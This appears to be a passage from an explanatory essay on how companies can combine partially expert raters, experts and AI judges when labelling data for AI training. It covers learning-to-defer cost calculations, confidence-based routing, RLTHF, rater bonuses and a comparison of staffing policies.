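Using mixed pairs on a random sample makes more sense. With 100 items, the company would expect about 27 disagreements, 16 of them on misleading items. The expert can explain what went wrong in each, and the company can look for other questions where the same rule applies.

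*OMIBench* also had a check of this kind, in which senior reviewers re-evaluated a random 5% of the new or changed items each week without knowing who had worked on them. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI for recruitment, also kept its quality check separate from escalation. One expert reviewed every record first, and others took part through escalation, so agreement among them was not independent evidence. The project therefore collected two separate judgments for 760 records.

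### When an expert's answer is worth its cost

"Learning to defer" is the study of when a system should make a decision itself and when it should hand the decision to someone else. The basic rule compares expected losses. If a wrong rating costs $L$ and an expert's rating costs $c$, the company should pass an item on when

$$p_{\text{rater}}\,L > p_{\text{expert}}\,L + c$$

where each $p$ is the probability of a wrong rating.

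Suppose a wrong rating does $100 of damage and an expert charges $20 per item. For an ordinary item, the expected loss from the partially expert rater's errors is $10. Passing the item to the expert costs $25, which is $5 in expected errors plus the $20 fee, so the company should leave it with the rater. For a misleading item, the expected loss with the rater is $90 and passing it on costs $35, so the company should send it to the expert.

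If 20% of items are misleading and the company can't tell which, it has to compare the averages, which are $26 and $27. It would then keep every item, including the 200 misleading ones on which an expert would have saved $55 each.

Stated confidence doesn't help tell the two kinds of item apart if raters are equally sure about both. A rater who reports 90% confidence on everything appears to have an expected loss of $10 on each item, so the company keeps every item. Correcting the confidence with overall scores on gold items doesn't solve this. The company learns that "90% sure" means right 74% of the time, so the expected loss rises to $26 on each item, and it still keeps them all. The company needs to make the correction separately for the fields or kinds of question where the rater goes wrong.

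*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that uses more detail about each expert's errors. An AI model first lists possible answers, and the list should contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks an expert based on which answers each expert tends to confuse. A doctor who often mistakes one rash for another would not receive a question about those two. The system needs to see how each expert answers questions whose correct answers are known, and gold items could serve as those questions.

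Experts also have to answer some questions before anyone can learn when to consult them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally didn't account for this work, and tries to limit it.

In 2023, Barnett and colleagues studied which "teacher" to consult in reward learning when several differ in reliability, and found that a less reliable teacher is sometimes more informative. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better of two answers, which shows their order but not the size of the gap between them. If a noisier rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of one point. This works only when the rater's errors are random, not when they come from a half-learned rule.

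*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) deals with predictable errors. For example, a weather model may follow daily changes well but always forecast too high. Its raw forecasts look too inaccurate to pay for, but subtracting the usual error makes them useful. The paper's method learns how to correct each expert and when to pay for an answer. On four sets of test data, it cost less overall than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

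In principle, a company could correct raters the same way. When there are only two answers, a rater who is wrong on 90% of misleading items is as informative as one who is right on 90% of them, because the company can reverse the rater's choices. But it would have to know which items are misleading. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the true outcome becomes known after every prediction, as it does with the weather, whereas a company rarely finds out which of two medical answers was right.

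### Letting AI rate the items it is sure about

When the rater is an AI model, a company can use the model's confidence to decide which items people should see. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that matched the most common one. People recruited online also judged the sentences. The researchers kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the human raters' majority verdict for the rest.

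| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations | 91.3% |

In the combined system, people judged only 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority judgment was right 71.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

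About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences it was confident about, so under a confidence rule no person would see them. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, the system would have reached only about 93.5% accuracy. A company that relies on AI confidence therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

The kind of help people received made a large difference. On the uncertain sentences, search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's own verdict was right, and didn't measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided people where the AI was wrong, as did people who saw the verdict with a confidence score. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts prevented this over-reliance but didn't help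 them where the AI was right.

The quotations stopped helping once the raters had gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the uncertain sentences, seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74% to 70%. The raters had gained practice at fact-checking, which isn't the same as training in a subject, but a company that tests an AI assistant on beginners still shouldn't assume it will suit more experienced raters.

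### Sending people the hard comparisons

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to the choices used to train reward models. GPT-4o chose an answer from every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's choice.

They kept the choice where the support was strong and reversed it, without asking anyone, where the scores strongly favoured the other answer. For the other pairs near the bottom of the ranking, they used human choices. They gave these extra weight, trained a new reward model and repeated the process several times.

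When people judged 6% of the pairs in a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people judged 7% of the pairs. Each human judgment added about 16 times as much accuracy on the first dataset as it did when the researchers picked pairs at random, and about five times as much on the second.

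However, Xu and colleagues collected no new ratings for this experiment. They took the "human" choices from existing public datasets, and these choices did not come from subject experts. To remove mistakes, they reversed 20–25% of the choices because a reward model trained on the original choices predicted the opposite. Models trained on the altered choices did perform better. But the choices treated as correct had already been changed to match a reward model's predictions, which probably made the method look better than it would with fresh ratings.

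The method could also miss the errors that matter most here. If GPT-4o consistently follows a bad rule, the reward model will learn the rule and strongly support the wrong choices, so people won't see them. The researchers planned to check strongly supported pairs, but on less than 0.1% of the data. A check that small is enough to show that GPT-4o has misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss an error confined to a few drug interactions.

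### What pay can and cannot fix

Some bad ratings come from carelessness, which a company can reduce with checks and bonuses. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who either considers a comparison carefully or picks at random. They calculate how many ratings an expert must inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. On three of the four public datasets they used, the number was roughly 100 to 500 per rater, because many comparisons were so close that even careful raters disagreed. They point out that a company that can pay for that much expert time might as well have the experts do the rating.

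Their cheaper alternative is to show raters some of the same comparisons twice and check whether they make the same choice. This catches people who pick at random, but a medical student who always rejects beta blockers will reject them both times and pass the check. A bonus for agreeing with other students would be worse, since it would reward students who share that rule.

Liu and colleagues also compare a pass-mark bonus, which pays a fixed amount above a certain score, with a linear bonus, which rises steadily with the score. Because checks are never perfect, the company always does somewhat worse than if it could observe quality directly. When it checks four times as many ratings, this shortfall drops to about a quarter of its original size with a linear bonus, but only to about 44% with a pass-mark bonus. The company therefore makes better use of a large number of checks with a linear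 bonus.

Bonuses alone do not seem to make raters much more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, which is not a significant difference. Raters with the bonus did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, though the evidence was borderline. The bonus did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI's verdicts.

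In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators described videos, and reviewers earned a bonus for correcting the annotators' mistakes but lost money if a correction was wrong. Senior staff checked a random selection of the reviewers' work. The penalty is essential for partially expert reviewers, because a bonus alone would encourage them to overrule good answers. The penalty only works if the person checking the correction knows the exceptions to the rule the reviewer applied.

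### How one project uses its experts

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. Before experts produce gold labels, the team revises the written guidelines and runs a calibration round, in which the experts practise on shared examples. Such a round can teach everyone the same mistake. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of AI content moderation, handled this risk sensibly. Its calibration round set common criteria, including when to call a case undecidable, but did not push annotators to agree on ambiguous cases. The annotators then worked independently.

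For one stage of training, experts on the Thomson project also asked an early model questions on subjects including law and medicine, and corrected or rewrote its replies. The team then trained the model to prefer the expert's version to the original. Correcting a reply takes longer than choosing between answers, but it shows what the expert thought was wrong.

The team also had experts check every list of points that an AI judge uses to score answers to legal questions. The judge makes the list for each question from an expert's model answer. The experts found that about 12% of the points needed changing. The judge's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of four experienced legal experts, compared with 0.35 for an AI judge that gave a single overall score.

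Checking a list is a good use of expert time, because the judge can then apply it to any number of answers. But if the expert misses a wrong point, it skews the judgment of every answer in the same direction. The lists therefore need an expert who really knows the question, even if partially expert raters can do much of the other work.

### Exclude, restrict, train or pair

The table uses the invented raters to roughly compare what a company could do with its partially expert raters. The batch again has 1,000 items, 200 of them misleading. In the "restrict" row, the company sends experts the items in fields where its raters did badly on gold items, so experts receive 70% of the misleading items and 10% of the ordinary ones. In the "train" row, training raises the raters' accuracy on misleading items from 10% to 60%.

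| Policy | Correct ratings | Expert ratings needed | View it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep partially expert raters on everything | 740 | 0 | More knowledge helps |
| Exclude them and use novices | 500 | 0 | Partial knowledge does harm |
| Exclude them and use experts | 930 | 1,000 | None, if the experts know the field |
| Restrict them by field | 849 | 220 | None |
| Train them on the exceptions | 840 | 0 | More knowledge helps |
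| Pair each with an expert, and have a second expert settle disagreements | 940 | 1,268 | None |

Replacing partially expert raters with novices is the worst policy in this example. Even if most items were misleading, collecting no ratings would usually be better than paying for guesses.

Restricting raters by field adds the most correct ratings per expert rating. It adds 109 correct ratings for 220 expert ratings, while using experts for everything adds 190 for 1,000. The company also doesn't have to decide which view is right, because it acts on its own raters' results. A neurologist who does well on heart questions can keep rating them. Matching people to fields by job title alone would assume that fit matters most, and the evidence for narrow matching is weak. The calculation assumes that misleading items cluster in certain fields. If they are scattered evenly, restricting raters by field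 can't separate them.

Training is attractive if the work will last long enough to recoup the cost. In the video project, new annotators usually needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on an exam, and this was the project's largest cost. Teaching a medical student a list of exceptions might take far less time. But another general course could repeat the textbook rules, so the training should concentrate on cases where those rules fail. The company should then test raters on exceptions it hasn't taught them, because a test on the taught ones would only show whether they remember the list.

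Pairing every rater with an expert costs more than using experts alone and adds only ten correct ratings. Pairs are more useful for regularly checking a small random sample of items, including some from fields where the raters have done well. The company has to keep checking as the model changes, because training can raise the share of misleading items.
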